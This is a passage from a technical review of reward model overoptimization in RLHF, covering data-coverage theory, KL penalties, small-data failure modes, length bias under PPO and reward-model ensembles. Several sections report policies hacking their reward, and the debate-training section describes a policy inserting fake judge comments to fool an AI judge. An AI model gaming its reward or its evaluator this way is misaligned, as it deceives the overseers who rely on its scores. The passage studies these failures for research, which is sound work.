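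Like the measured curve, the law gives no reason to expect a threshold near 2,000 comparisons. Whatever the value of p, each added comparison raises the ceiling most when there are few of them. But the law sets only a ceiling, so it doesn't rule out a threshold. A real reward model could gain far less from its first 2,000 comparisons than the ceiling allows.

### Why gold reward never falls in the proof

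Overoptimization can't occur with the proxy that Aouad and colleagues use in their proof. They define an answer's proxy reward as its expected gold reward given all the comparisons. An answer that nobody compared gets an average score. If two answers were compared only with each other and the labels are noiseless, the winner scores 0.56σ above average. Averaged over the possible gold rewards, a policy's gold reward then equals its proxy reward, so raising one raises the other. Once the policy has used all the information in the comparisons, more optimization neither raises nor lowers its expected gold reward. The warning against too large a K therefore comes from experiments with real reward models, not from the theorem.

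Ordinary reward model training doesn't produce such a proxy, because it fits the scores that make the recorded labels most probable. If an answer wins its only comparison, the loss keeps falling as the answer's score rises, so only the limits of the model and its training keep the score from growing without bound. A policy trained to maximize these scores can favor the answers with the least evidence behind them.

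### An error that more data never corrects

In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) construct an example in which a policy makes this mistake no matter how large the dataset grows. Unlike Aouad and colleagues, they assume that answers share features and that gold reward is a weighted sum of those features. Liu and colleagues explain that learning the weights is then a logistic regression on the difference between the two answers' features.

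The example has four answers and two features that matter. The first feature lowers gold reward by 1, and the second raises it by 0.1. All but one of the n comparisons are between A and B.

| Answer | First feature | Second feature | Gold reward | Comparisons that include it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | −0.9 | n − 1 |
| B | Yes | No | −1.0 | n |
| C | No | No | 0 | 1 |
| D | No | Yes | 0.1 | 0 |

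A and B differ only in the second feature, so comparing them many times determines that feature's weight very precisely but provides no information about the first feature. Only the single comparison between B and C does that. C is better, but under the Bradley-Terry formula B still wins 27% of the time. When B wins, the best-fitting weight for the first feature is positive, and the reward model scores A and B above C and D. A policy that picks the highest-scoring answer then loses at least one point of gold reward. Zhu and colleagues show that the average loss stays above 0.1 for any n over 500.

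Nearly every held-out comparison would also be between A and B, where the reward model is about as accurate as the noisy labels allow. A developer would therefore struggle to notice from held-out accuracy that the policy chooses one of the two worst answers.

Their remedy is a pessimistic estimate. It keeps every set of weights that fits the comparisons reasonably well, and scores each policy by the lowest gold reward that any of those weights would give it. One comparison leaves the weight of the first feature very uncertain, so A and B score poorly. C and D don't have that feature, and the data are enough to show that D is better than C. The loss now shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

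D is the right choice even though it never appeared in a comparison. Coverage in this theory is about features, and the comparisons between A and B had already measured the one feature that separates D from C. The general guarantee for the pessimistic policy, leaving out constants, is

loss ≤ √(d/n) × coverage term

where d is the number of features. The coverage term is small if the compared answers differ in the same features that make the best policy's answers good, and it can be enormous if they don't. Zhu and colleagues also proved that no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor.

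By this formula, a hundred times as many comparisons reduce the loss to a tenth. This result can't be compared directly with raising the ceiling by a quarter, because the loss is measured from the best possible policy and the ceiling is measured from the starting policy. The formula also requires a lot of data to give a useful guarantee. With the 4,096 features of LLaMA 7B and a coverage term of 1, bringing the loss down to 0.1 would take about 410,000 comparisons. Reward models work with far fewer, presumably because a small part of those features accounts for most of people's preferences. For nonlinear reward models, the error bound that Zhu and colleagues could prove doesn't shrink to zero however much data there is.

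### How a KL penalty changes the requirement

In the four-answer example, the policy always chooses the answer with the highest score. A KL penalty prevents that. If β is the strength of the penalty and η = 1/β, the best policy under the penalty multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(η × reward) and then rescales the results to add up to 1. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, no answer can become more than e^η times as likely as it was. Answers sampled from the starting policy therefore always cover the best policy to some degree.

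Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, used this fact to prove that the plain estimate is good enough, with no pessimism, when there is a KL penalty. If the comparisons come from the starting policy, the number that guarantees a loss of at most ε is

6η · e^(2η+1) · log(N/δ) / ε

where N is the number of reward functions under consideration and δ is the accepted chance of failure. This doesn't contradict the four-answer example, because the requirement explodes as the penalty weakens. The factor 6η · e^(2η+1) is about 120 at η = 1 and 1.8 million at η = 5. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, mention that the best β for InstructGPT was about 0.01 to 0.02, which makes η 50 to 100. At η = 50 the factor is about 10⁴⁶, so the guarantee has no practical value there.

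A KL penalty also improves the rate at which comparisons reduce the loss. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, were the first to show that the number of samples needed can grow as 1/ε when ε is small, where earlier analyses had given 1/ε². To cut the loss to a tenth, a developer then needs ten times as many comparisons instead of a hundred times as many. With the penalty, the objective is curved like the top of a hill, so a small error in the reward model costs an amount proportional to its square:

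loss ≤ η × average squared error of the reward model

The average squared error and the loss both fall as 1/n, which is provably the best rate any method can achieve from comparisons. But the loss is the shortfall from the best policy's score on an objective that includes the penalty. When the penalty is strong, that policy is easy to match because it barely differs from the starting one.

### What the data have to cover

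The guarantees depend on which policies the data must cover. The strictest condition requires the starting policy to give a reasonable probability to every answer any policy might choose. Language models can't meet it, since almost any specific paragraph has a vanishingly small probability. A weaker condition requires the data to cover only policies within a certain KL divergence of the starting policy.

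*Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) showed that the 1/ε rate requires coverage of the best policy under the penalty, and that this coverage is sufficient with a pessimistic estimate. The simpler of the paper's two measures of coverage, C, is the largest factor by which that policy raises the probability of any answer. The main analysis uses numerical ratings, and the paper extends it to comparisons. C depends on the strength of the penalty, because the penalty determines which policy is best. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) makes this dependence explicit in its notation for the coverage coefficient.

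Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, worked out nearly exact rates for a finite set of S prompts and A answers, again with numerical ratings. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the loss is

- ηSAC/n when the penalty is strong
- √(SAC/n) when the penalty is weak

and the change comes at η = √(n/(SAC)). Suppose that SAC is 1,000 and there are 100,000 ratings. The loss is then about 0.01 at η = 1 and rises to about 0.1 at η = 10, where it levels off. The same data can thus be plentiful for a cautious policy and rather thin for an ambitious one.

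This theory treats a whole answer as a single action. Far more questions remain open for agents that take many steps. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (2026) reports that the best earlier guarantee under this kind of coverage grew with the seventh power of the number of steps.

The rates that Ji and colleagues found also lead to the same logarithm as the advice from Aouad and colleagues. KL divergence is an average of the logarithms of probability ratios, so it can't exceed log C. If the best policy is K nats from the starting policy, C is at least e^K, and the number of samples has to grow at least that fast to keep the loss constant. Both analyses arrive at this exponential growth by treating answers as unrelated, so that rating one gives no information about another.

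When answers share features, covering them can take far fewer comparisons. For a linear reward model, Zhao and colleagues note in their 2024 paper that a starting policy with well-spread answers can have a squared coverage coefficient proportional to the number of features, however improbable the target answers are. This may be why PPO runs have gone far beyond log M nats before gold reward collapsed. The safe distance therefore depends on which features varied in the comparisons, and can't be determined from the number of comparisons alone.

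## Do reward models trained on little data fail in a different way under PPO?

Indirect evidence suggests that reward models trained on little data mostly fail in the same way under PPO as those trained on more, only sooner. Gao and colleagues and Coste and colleagues both varied the number of comparisons under PPO, but they reported how gold reward rose and fell, not how the answers changed. The rest of the evidence comes from theory, simulated robots and experiments that varied something other than the number of comparisons.

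The type of failure matters because it determines the remedy. Collecting more comparisons reduces errors caused by chance in a small sample, but a reward model's mistaken preference for long answers can persist even with ten times as much data of the same kind.

### Three hypotheses

A reward model trained on little data may fail in the same way as one trained on more, only earlier in PPO. If so, a reward model would overrate long or formulaic answers whether it learned from 2,000 comparisons or 50,000, but gold reward would peak earlier and lower with the smaller dataset. The overoptimized answers should then look alike at every dataset size.

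A small dataset may also produce its own kind of failure. The policy might exploit errors specific to one sample of comparisons, so reward models trained on different samples would lead to different exploits. Or the reward model might learn little beyond one crude feature, such as response length, so every sample would lead to the same simple exploit.

With even fewer comparisons, the reward model may provide no usable signal, as Gao and colleagues found below about 2,000. Best-of-n is then harmless because it amounts to picking an answer at random. PPO is riskier because it changes the policy itself, and most arbitrary changes to a language model make its text worse, so gold reward could fall from the first step.

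### Selecting on noise

When the proxy reward is the gold reward X plus an independent error Z, only part of the proxy gain is real. The formula from Gao and colleagues is

gold gain = proxy gain × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

This is exact if X and Z are both normally distributed, and nearly exact if X is normal and the errors are small. If the noise has four times the variance of the signal, a fifth of the proxy gain is real.

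In the simplest statistical models, error variance is inversely proportional to the number of comparisons. Suppose signal and noise have equal variance at 8,000 comparisons, so half of the proxy gain is real. The real share would then be 80% at 32,000 comparisons, 20% at 2,000 and 1% at 80. By this reasoning, no sharp boundary separates a noisy reward model from one with no signal.

Under these assumptions, gold reward never falls. It can fall if errors are occasionally enormous, because the highest-scoring answers are then the ones with enormous errors, and their quality is about average. Even then, best-of-n can't push gold reward below its starting level as long as errors are unrelated to quality, because a better answer is always more likely to be picked. So if gold reward ends up lower than it began, the errors must be related to properties of the answers.

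The errors of a real reward model are usually consistent across prompts, even when they come from chance in the data. Suppose that in a set of 500 comparisons, answers that began by restating the question happened to win more often. The reward model then gives restating a bonus. This is sampling error, since another 500 comparisons might have produced no bonus or a penalty. But the bonus stays fixed during PPO training, so the policy can learn to collect it on every prompt.

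### Extrapolating beyond the data

Gold reward can fall much further when the policy takes a feature beyond the range labelers saw. Suppose an answer of x hundred words has quality x(4 − x), and every answer in the comparisons has between 50 and 150 words. The longer answer is better in every pair, so the reward model learns to reward length.

| Length of answer | True quality |
|---|---|
| 100 words | 3 |
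| 200 words | 4 |
| 400 words | 0 |
| 800 words | −32 |

The proxy reward keeps rising with length while quality falls without limit. A few comparisons with 500-word answers would reveal the reward model's error, whereas a million more between answers of 50 to 150 words would only reinforce it.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in gold reward to poor coverage. They mention that in other experiments with the InstructGPT setup, optimized policies wrote very long answers where a short one would have been better. A related error does less damage. If long answers are better only because informative answers tend to be long, padding an answer doesn't improve it, and gold reward lags behind proxy reward much as it does with noise.

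The number of comparisons affects how crudely a reward model extrapolates. *WorldPM* found that reward models learn to favor longer answers long before they learn the exceptions, so one trained on few comparisons may favor length without having learned any of them.

### One lucky win

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, trace overoptimization to answers that the dataset rarely compares. Their example is similar to the four-answer one from 2023, but simpler. Answer A has a gold reward of 1, and answers B and C have 0. The dataset compares A with B 1,000 times and A with C once.

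The single comparison between A and C again has a 27% chance of wrongly favoring C. If it does, the best-fitting gap between their scores is infinite, and a policy that maximizes the score always chooses C and earns nothing. If A wins, the fitted gap is also infinite but has the right sign.

For any dataset of more than 500 comparisons, Zhu and colleagues construct a problem of this kind in which the chance of failure is at least 9%. This is roughly the chance that C appears in exactly one comparison and wins it. If each of the n comparisons has a 1-in-n chance of involving C, the chance that exactly one does is about 37%. C then has a 27% chance of winning, so the overall chance is about 10%. Failure becomes more likely as the number of rare answers grows. If A is compared once with each of ten answers like C, the chance that at least one of them wins is 96%.

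The three-answer example also applies to language models, with features in place of answers. A reward model that is a weighted sum of 4,096 features, like the one for LLaMA 7B, can normally fit any 2,000 labels perfectly, mistakes included, because it has more weights than labels. The loss then keeps falling as the weights grow, and nothing in the data limits the scores. With 200,000 comparisons, labels that contradict each other would limit most of the weights. Small datasets therefore have their own kind of failure, in which PPO pushes the policy toward whatever feature was preferred in the only comparison that tested it.

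That failure takes time to develop during training. Zhu and colleagues show that if all scores start equal, a single update on the whole dataset moves each answer's score in proportion to its wins minus its losses. In the example, A would have about 731 wins and 269 losses against B, plus the loss to C, for 461 net wins. C would have 1. A therefore stays far ahead after one step, and C overtakes it only if training continues long enough. This may be partly why developers often train reward models for a single pass.

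Coste and colleagues made five passes over their data, so the lucky wins had more time to take effect. But gold reward did not change when Gao and colleagues made four passes instead of one over 2,000 comparisons, which is some evidence against this mechanism in practice.

Zhu and colleagues propose a remedy that also tests their explanation. After each pass, they replace every label with a weighted average of the label and the reward model's current prediction. The scores adjust before the labels change much when there are many similar comparisons, but when there are few, the scores barely change, so the prediction stays close to 50% and the label drifts toward a tie.

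The experiments used reward models of 125 million to 3 billion parameters and a 125-million-parameter policy. The prompts and answers came from Bai and colleagues' dataset, and a 6-billion-parameter reward model supplied new labels and the gold reward. Gold reward began to fall within a few thousand PPO steps with ordinary training but kept rising with smoothed labels.

That is consistent with the explanation but doesn't confirm it. Smoothing makes the reward model less confident about every comparison, not only the rare ones, and the team did not check whether the exploited answers had rare features. They also did not vary the number of comparisons. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that bias in the data, as well as chance, may contribute to overoptimization.

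### What the comparisons leave undetermined

If small datasets leave a lot to chance, reward models trained on the same comparisons should still differ. To measure how much, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained the language model T5 five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each copy five times, which gave them 25 reward models per task and size. For two of the tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and answering as a helpful assistant, people had labeled the comparisons. For the third, writing factually consistent summaries, the data were judgments about whether one text follows from another.

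The comparisons were enough to give the reward models similar held-out accuracy, but not to make them agree on which of the best answers to choose. The largest models, with 3 billion parameters, averaged 71.4% accuracy on summaries (standard deviation 0.8 points) and 69.2% on assistant answers (standard deviation 0.6 points). But two of these models from different pretraining runs agreed on the best of 16 summaries only 40% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance.

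Eisenstein and colleagues also published the scores that other reward models gave to the answers each model chose, so we can test the noise formula. The gains below are relative to the average answer.

| Task | n | Gain by the choosing model's own score | Gain by models with other pretraining | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 2 | 0.64 | 0.49 | 76% |
| Summaries | 16 | 1.78 | 1.35 | 76% |
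| Summaries | 64 | 2.21 | 1.68 | 76% |
| Assistant | 2 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 82% |
| Assistant | 16 | 1.51 | 1.23 | 81% |
| Assistant | 32 | 1.71 | 1.38 | 81% |

If PPO were selecting on noise, the share would stay constant, and it barely changes. Errors specific to one model make up about a quarter of the variance in its scores for summaries, if we count whatever the reward models agree on as signal. Some of that shared signal is also wrong, since all the models learned from the same labels. They also saw the same comparisons, so their scores differ only because of random seeds. Reward models trained on separate samples would presumably differ more, especially if the samples were small.

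This pattern was not stable under PPO. Every 2,000 steps, Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five summaries of each post from the policy and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. Agreement fell as training went on, most of all with a weak KL penalty and for models from different pretraining runs. Part of this drop may occur because a trained policy writes summaries of more similar quality, which are harder to rank consistently. But Coste and colleagues found the same trend in a measure that doesn't depend on ranking. When they used PPO to raise the average score of five reward models, the variance among the five scores nearly tripled during training with clean labels and grew about 2.5 times with 25% label noise.

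So the policy moves to answers for which the comparisons constrain the reward models less. That fits the hypothesis that the policy exploits errors specific to one reward model. But some exploits were common to several models. Lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the comparison data. After PPO, they made up about half of the answers for three of the five reward models whose policies the team examined.

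### Robots with 780, 7,140 and 52,326 comparisons

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) comes closest to a direct test. The team trained reward models for simulated robots on three amounts of data, optimized a policy against each and looked at what the robots did. Each task's true reward function supplied error-free labels. The team used PPO for feeding a patient and scratching an itch, and soft actor-critic, a different reinforcement learning algorithm, for reaching a target.

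Held-out accuracy was at least 87% for every task and dataset size, and it rose with more data. The share of attempts in which the robot succeeded was often dismal:

| Task | 780 comparisons | 7,140 | 52,326 | Policy trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 4% | 5% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 6% | 44% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 0% | 0.3% | 1% | 97% |
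| Running (HalfCheetah) | 40% | 65% | 33% | 86% |

A low success rate could also mean that the policy hadn't learned to earn the reward. To rule this out, Tien and colleagues checked whether the reward model scored the failed policy trained on it above a policy that does the task well. For reaching, feeding and scratching, it did so at every dataset size, so the failures came from the reward model, even with 52,326 comparisons.

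The failures came from features that happened to correlate with success in the data. In most of the feeding examples, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to give more reward the further the spoon moved in that direction, so the robot moved it past the patient's face and behind the head. In the reaching data, faster arm movement correlated with slightly higher reward, so the policy folded the arm and spun it at speeds absent from the reward model's training data. Both failures involve the same kind of extrapolation that ruins answers in the length example.

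More comparisons helped a lot with feeding but hardly at all with scratching. For reaching, success rose from 4% to 10%, but the average true reward fell from about −13 to −43, compared with −6 for a policy trained on the true reward. The larger dataset seems to have made the policy's mistake more extreme. Tien and colleagues describe the exploits only for the largest dataset, so it's unclear whether the robot also spun its arm when the reward model was trained on 780 comparisons.

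Running is the only task where a small dataset failed in a way that a large one did not. With 780 comparisons, the reward model scored the failed policy above the good one. With 7,140, it scored them about equally, and with 52,326 it scored the good policy clearly higher. The 33% success rate with 52,326 comparisons therefore reflects a failure of reinforcement learning, which better training would probably fix. Tien and colleagues think more data helped here because the true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the reward model received directly as an input. Scratching depends on a combination of position, force and movement, and reward models learned it much better once the team added an input that recorded whether a scratch had happened.

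These results are imperfect evidence about scarce data. The team paired every recorded attempt with every other, so the 780 comparisons came from 40 attempts and the 52,326 from 324. Comparisons rose 67-fold, but attempts rose only eightfold. The reward models were also small networks trained from random weights. A pretrained language model would probably start out better at picking out the features that matter. Still, larger networks didn't solve the problem here, and with 780 comparisons they tended to produce worse policies.

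In one experiment where the simulated labeler sometimes made mistakes, adding data made the policies worse, even though the share of wrong labels stayed close to 3%.

### Length under PPO

For language models, the best-documented crude feature is length. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained LLaMA 7B models with PPO on three datasets and measured how much of the gain in proxy reward came from longer answers. They grouped answers of similar length and compared the gain within each group with the overall gain.

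| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Answering questions | Technical questions | Conversation |
| Source of labels | People | Forum votes | Automatic |
| Comparisons | 19,600 | 100,000 | 40,000 |
| Average length in the data | 169 tokens | 236 | 45 |
| Length before and after PPO | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

On WebGPT, the only one of the three datasets with direct human judgments, nearly all of the reward under PPO came from longer answers. On RLCD, the policy's answers were about twice as long after PPO as the average answer in the comparison data.

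In the table, the share of the gain not due to length rises with the number of comparisons, but the amount of data may not be the cause, because the tasks and labels differ too. Singhal and colleagues did not vary the number of comparisons within a dataset. The Stack policy also started close to the maximum answer length, so it had little room to gain reward by writing longer answers.

In another experiment, they balanced the WebGPT comparisons so that longer answers no longer won more often, and the reward model's accuracy dropped from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance. On Stack, it dropped from 70% to 61.9%. Balancing may have left fewer comparisons to learn from, which would explain part of the drop. Even so, the WebGPT reward model, trained on nearly 20,000 human comparisons, seems to have learned little except that longer answers tend to win.

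The team then removed the reward model and used PPO only to bring answers close to a target length. On WebGPT, a simulated judge chose the resulting answers over the starting policy's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary PPO. On RLCD, the figures were 64% and 63%. A policy can therefore appear to improve by a common measure while optimizing one crude feature. The judge was a group of language models and may be biased toward long answers, so these results don't show that people are happier with longer answers.

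Tripling the KL penalty shortened the average WebGPT answer from 230 tokens to 120, but the reward gain was also much smaller, and 85% of it still came from length. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) offers a plausible reason why policies so often raise reward this way: producing a surface feature is easier than reasoning better, so policies learn to do it first.

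### The same reward models under best-of-n and PPO

The optimizer also affects what failure looks like. Coste and colleagues published sample answers from policies optimized against a single 44-million-parameter reward model. Asked for an analogy to explain cloud computing, the PPO policy wrote that the cloud is the future of technology, then kept rephrasing that claim until it ran out of space. Best-of-n sampling, with n = 12,500, produced three sentences that compared cloud computing to the sky without explaining it. Asked for the airport closest to Seattle, best-of-n named the right one but added an irrelevant and garbled claim about a flight from San Francisco.

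Coste and colleagues conclude that the reward model had learned to reward length regardless of content. This fits the PPO answers better than the best-of-n ones, because if length alone earned a high score, the highest-scoring of 12,500 samples should also have been long. Perhaps the starting policy almost never wrote long answers to these prompts, or the reward model overrated only a certain kind of long answer, but two prompts are too few to tell.

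Best-of-n will almost never find some answers, however highly the reward model scores them, because it can only choose from what the starting policy writes. It can make an answer at most n times as likely as it was. Suppose that after each sentence, the starting policy has a 10% chance of adding a repetitive one. The chance of ten repetitive sentences in a row is then one in 10 billion. Even with 12,500 samples per prompt, such an answer would turn up for only about one prompt in 800,000.

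PPO can reach highly repetitive answers in stages. Answers with one repetitive sentence are common from the beginning. If they score higher, the next update makes repetition more likely, so answers with two or three repetitions begin to appear, and the reward model scores those too. Once the chance of another repetition has risen to 90%, ten in a row have a probability of 35%. That answer is now about 3.5 billion times as likely as it was at the start, a change of 22 nats. Best-of-12,500 can make any answer at most 12,500 times as likely, a change of 9.4 nats.

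Gao and colleagues describe best-of-n as a search close to the initial policy. Under PPO without a penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. But the two methods looked much more similar when they plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL divergence. At first PPO needed a larger rise in proxy reward to reach the same gold reward, but its gold reward then peaked higher. Repetitive text may not be a worse failure than a glib analogy, even if it looks like one.

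A reward model trained on few comparisons may be adequate for best-of-16 but dangerous for a long PPO run. Best-of-n mostly encounters the reward model's errors on ordinary answers, where the noise formula works well. PPO can follow an error to answers far outside the training data, where the reward model is extrapolating.

### Fewer questions and a weaker judge

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested a different kind of scarcity. They trained a policy from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class to solve mathematics problems, while the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, kept frozen, judged whether each answer was correct. They could tell when the policy was fooling the judge because they knew the correct answers. The paper is mainly about adding a critic that argues against the policy's solutions, but its baseline has only the policy and the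 judge.

In that baseline, the judge's reward rose while accuracy fell. The policy learned to declare problems flawed, write in an authoritative tone and insert fake comments from the judge. These comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60%.

When Kenton and colleagues trained a policy on a random 20% of the questions, it exploited the judge sooner and was less accurate on new questions. They suggest that the judge makes much the same mistakes on every question, while the mathematical skill needed varies more between questions. If so, a policy can learn to exploit the judge from a few problems but needs many to learn mathematics.

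This experiment varied the policy's training questions, not the number of comparisons. The judge was the same throughout and was not trained on this data. The result suggests that if a small project has few prompts as well as few comparisons, the policy may learn to exploit the reward model's general weaknesses during PPO before it learns much else.

In a more relevant experiment from the same paper, the team weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. The policy exploited the weakened judge faster, with similar tricks, especially comments written to look like the judge's. A language-model judge isn't a reward model trained on comparisons, but here a less accurate source of reward led to the same failure sooner.

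### Mostly the same failure, sooner

Eisenstein and colleagues have a comparable result for ordinary reward models. On the assistant task, their smallest reward models had an average accuracy of 66.7% and their largest 69.2%. If accuracy rises roughly one point per doubling of the data, a five- or sixfold difference in the number of comparisons would produce about the same gap. With a KL penalty of 0.1, PPO worked nearly as well with either size, and the policies' average scores from a larger reward model were 1.43 and 1.59. With a penalty of 0.025, the policies trained against the largest models reached 2.32, while those trained against the smallest fell to −0.35. The less accurate reward models were good enough for light optimization but failed when the policy moved further. This is only loose evidence about scarce comparisons, because the experiment varied model size rather than the amount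 of data.

The exploits reported in language models also occur with large datasets. Ziegler and colleagues' policy took to copying even after labelers had made 60,000 choices, and answers still grew longer with Stack's 100,000 comparisons. Similarly, in the experiments of Gao and colleagues and of Coste and colleagues, more comparisons raised the gold reward curve and made its fall smaller but did not eliminate the fall.

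Reward models trained on less data probably fail sooner in large part because they rely on a crude feature. They have learned fewer of the exceptions that would restrain the policy. If so, the crude-feature hypothesis and the early-failure hypothesis describe the same process at different stages.

Noise clearly matters too, because reward models with the same accuracy disagree about which answers are best. But independent noise can't push gold reward below its starting level, and gold reward does fall below that level in the worst failures under PPO. Features that won a few comparisons by luck could cause such a drop, and they are the best candidate for a failure specific to small datasets. Nobody running these experiments checked whether the exploited features had won only a few comparisons. Reward models probably lack a usable signal only when trained on the very smallest datasets, since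 Wolf and colleagues got some improvement from 1,000 comparisons before gold reward collapsed.

A direct test would be to draw several separate samples of 1,000, 5,000 and 25,000 comparisons from the same pool and train a reward model on each. Researchers would then run PPO until every policy had moved equally far from the starting policy, and have people describe how the answers had changed. If the 1,000-comparison runs all produced long, padded answers, like those from the 25,000-comparison runs but worse, the reward models trained on little data would have failed in the usual way. If the answers changed differently in each run, chance would be the main cause.

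## Do ensembles and uncertainty estimates make up for missing comparisons?

Ensembles and uncertainty estimates only partly make up for missing comparisons. A policy trained against several reward models at once can usually move further before gold reward falls than a policy trained against one, even if all the reward models learned from the same comparisons. But those reward models share many errors, and combining their scores doesn't correct the errors they all make. It is still unclear how many comparisons an ensemble can replace, because nearly every experiment used a single dataset size.

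Reward models that start from different random weights should give an answer similar scores when the comparisons determine how good it is. Otherwise, their scores should differ by chance. Disagreement is therefore a sign of sparse data, and lowering the reward wherever the models disagree steers the policy away from those answers. This is a rough substitute for Zhu, Jordan and Jiao's pessimistic estimate, which scores a policy by the lowest gold reward that fits the comparisons.

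### Three ways to combine the scores

Coste and colleagues compared three rules for turning the scores r₁ to r_k of k reward models into one reward:

- **Mean:** (r₁ + … + r_k) / k
- **Worst case:** the lowest of the k scores
- **Variance-penalized:** mean − λ × variance of the k scores

The variance here is the spread of the models' scores for one answer, and λ sets how heavily disagreement counts. Suppose five reward models score one answer 1, 2, 2, 2 and 8, which gives a variance of 6.4, and each scores another answer 2.5.

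| Rule | Answer scored 1, 2, 2, 2, 8 | Answer scored 2.5 by all five |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Worst case | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Variance-penalized, λ = 0.5 | −0.2 | 2.5 |

Averaging still ranks the first answer higher because of the single 8. The other two rules rank the answer with similar scores across models higher. But they can also underrate a good answer when one model's score is too low. An answer with scores of 4, 4, 4, 4 and 0 is probably good, but the worst-case rule gives it 0.

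The worst-case rule can also fail because only differences between scores for the same prompt matter in training. One member of the ensemble may therefore score all the answers to a prompt five points lower than the other members do. The lowest score for that prompt then always comes from that member, and the ensemble is no better than a single model. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by adding a small term to the loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison toward zero.

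### Five small reward models with simulated labels

Coste and colleagues built their main ensemble from five 44-million-parameter reward models, each trained on all 46,000 simulated comparisons. With best-of-12,500 sampling, the ensembles finished with up to about 30% more gold reward than the average single model when the labels were clean, and up to about 75% more when 25% of the labels were wrong. They saw no overoptimization with either conservative rule, and saw it when averaging the models' rewards only if the labels were noisy.

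The improvement looks smaller in a prompt-by-prompt comparison than in those percentages. With noisy labels, the gold model gave a higher score to the variance-penalized ensemble's choice than to a single model's choice on 58% of prompts. The figure rose to 74% with reward models of 1.3 billion parameters. Plain averaging reached 72% at that size, so nearly all of the benefit came from having five models rather than the variance penalty.

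Overoptimization was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the conservative rules reduced it but did not eliminate it. A penalty weight of 0.01 prevented it with no notable loss of gold reward, while a single reward model needed a weight of 0.2 and lost a good deal of gold reward. Gold reward under the ensembles also stayed close to its best level when PPO ran for 10,000 steps instead of 3,000.

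The variance penalty seems to have worked by keeping the policy among answers that the five reward models scored similarly. With noisy labels, the variance among their scores grew only about 20% when PPO optimized the variance-penalized reward, far less than when it optimized their mean score.

But an answer can be bad even when the reward models agree on it. In the team's published samples, the policies trained with the two conservative rules both named the right airport for Seattle, but one put it 43 miles away and the other 70 miles east of the city. It is about 14 miles south of downtown. When explaining cloud computing, the variance-penalized policy repeatedly stated that users can access their data quickly and easily. Reward models this small have presumably learned very little geography, so a wrong distance wouldn't make their scores differ.

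### Ensembles trained on human comparisons

Eisenstein and colleagues tested ensembles on human-labeled comparisons, about 22,000 of them for the assistant task. They built two kinds of five-member ensemble from 25 reward models per task and model size. In a fine-tuning ensemble, the members come from the same pretrained language model and differ only in the random seed for reward model training. In a pretraining ensemble, each member comes from a separate pretraining run. No run covered the whole text corpus, so its members were also pretrained on different text.

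Pretraining ensembles worked better. The table shows how often the best-of-64 summary of a Reddit post beat one from the starting policy, according to a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons. Each ensemble scored summaries by the mean of its members' rewards.

| Size of each reward model | Single model | Fine-tuning ensemble | Pretraining ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
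| 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |

A pretraining ensemble of five 770-million-parameter models, 3.9 billion parameters in total, did about as well as a single 3-billion-parameter model. An ensemble of five of the smallest models did much worse than a single 770-million-parameter model, despite having more parameters. On this task, then, a developer who can get a larger pretrained model has little reason to run five small ones instead. On the assistant task, the ensemble of 770-million-parameter models did slightly better than the single 3-billion-parameter model, 79.2% against 77.9%.

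The PPO results show more clearly when an ensemble matters. These are average scores on the assistant task for policies trained against the smallest reward models, again with the mean:

| KL penalty | Single model | Fine-tuning ensemble | Pretraining ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

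Under a strong penalty, the policy stays close to its starting point and the kind of reward model hardly matters. As the penalty weakens, the single model fails first, then the fine-tuning ensemble, then the pretraining ensemble. An ensemble therefore lets the developer optimize further and reach a higher peak, but performance still declines after it. Coste and colleagues had found that overoptimization practically disappeared, but Eisenstein and colleagues describe their own results as more negative.

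Even these figures are probably too favorable, because the judge learned from the same comparisons as the reward models and may share their errors. When the team instead judged outputs with PaLM 2, which had not been trained on those comparisons, they found more exploitation under PPO. Single models still did significantly worse than ensembles in best-of-n. The advantage of pretraining ensembles over fine-tuning ensembles was significant for summaries but not for the assistant task.

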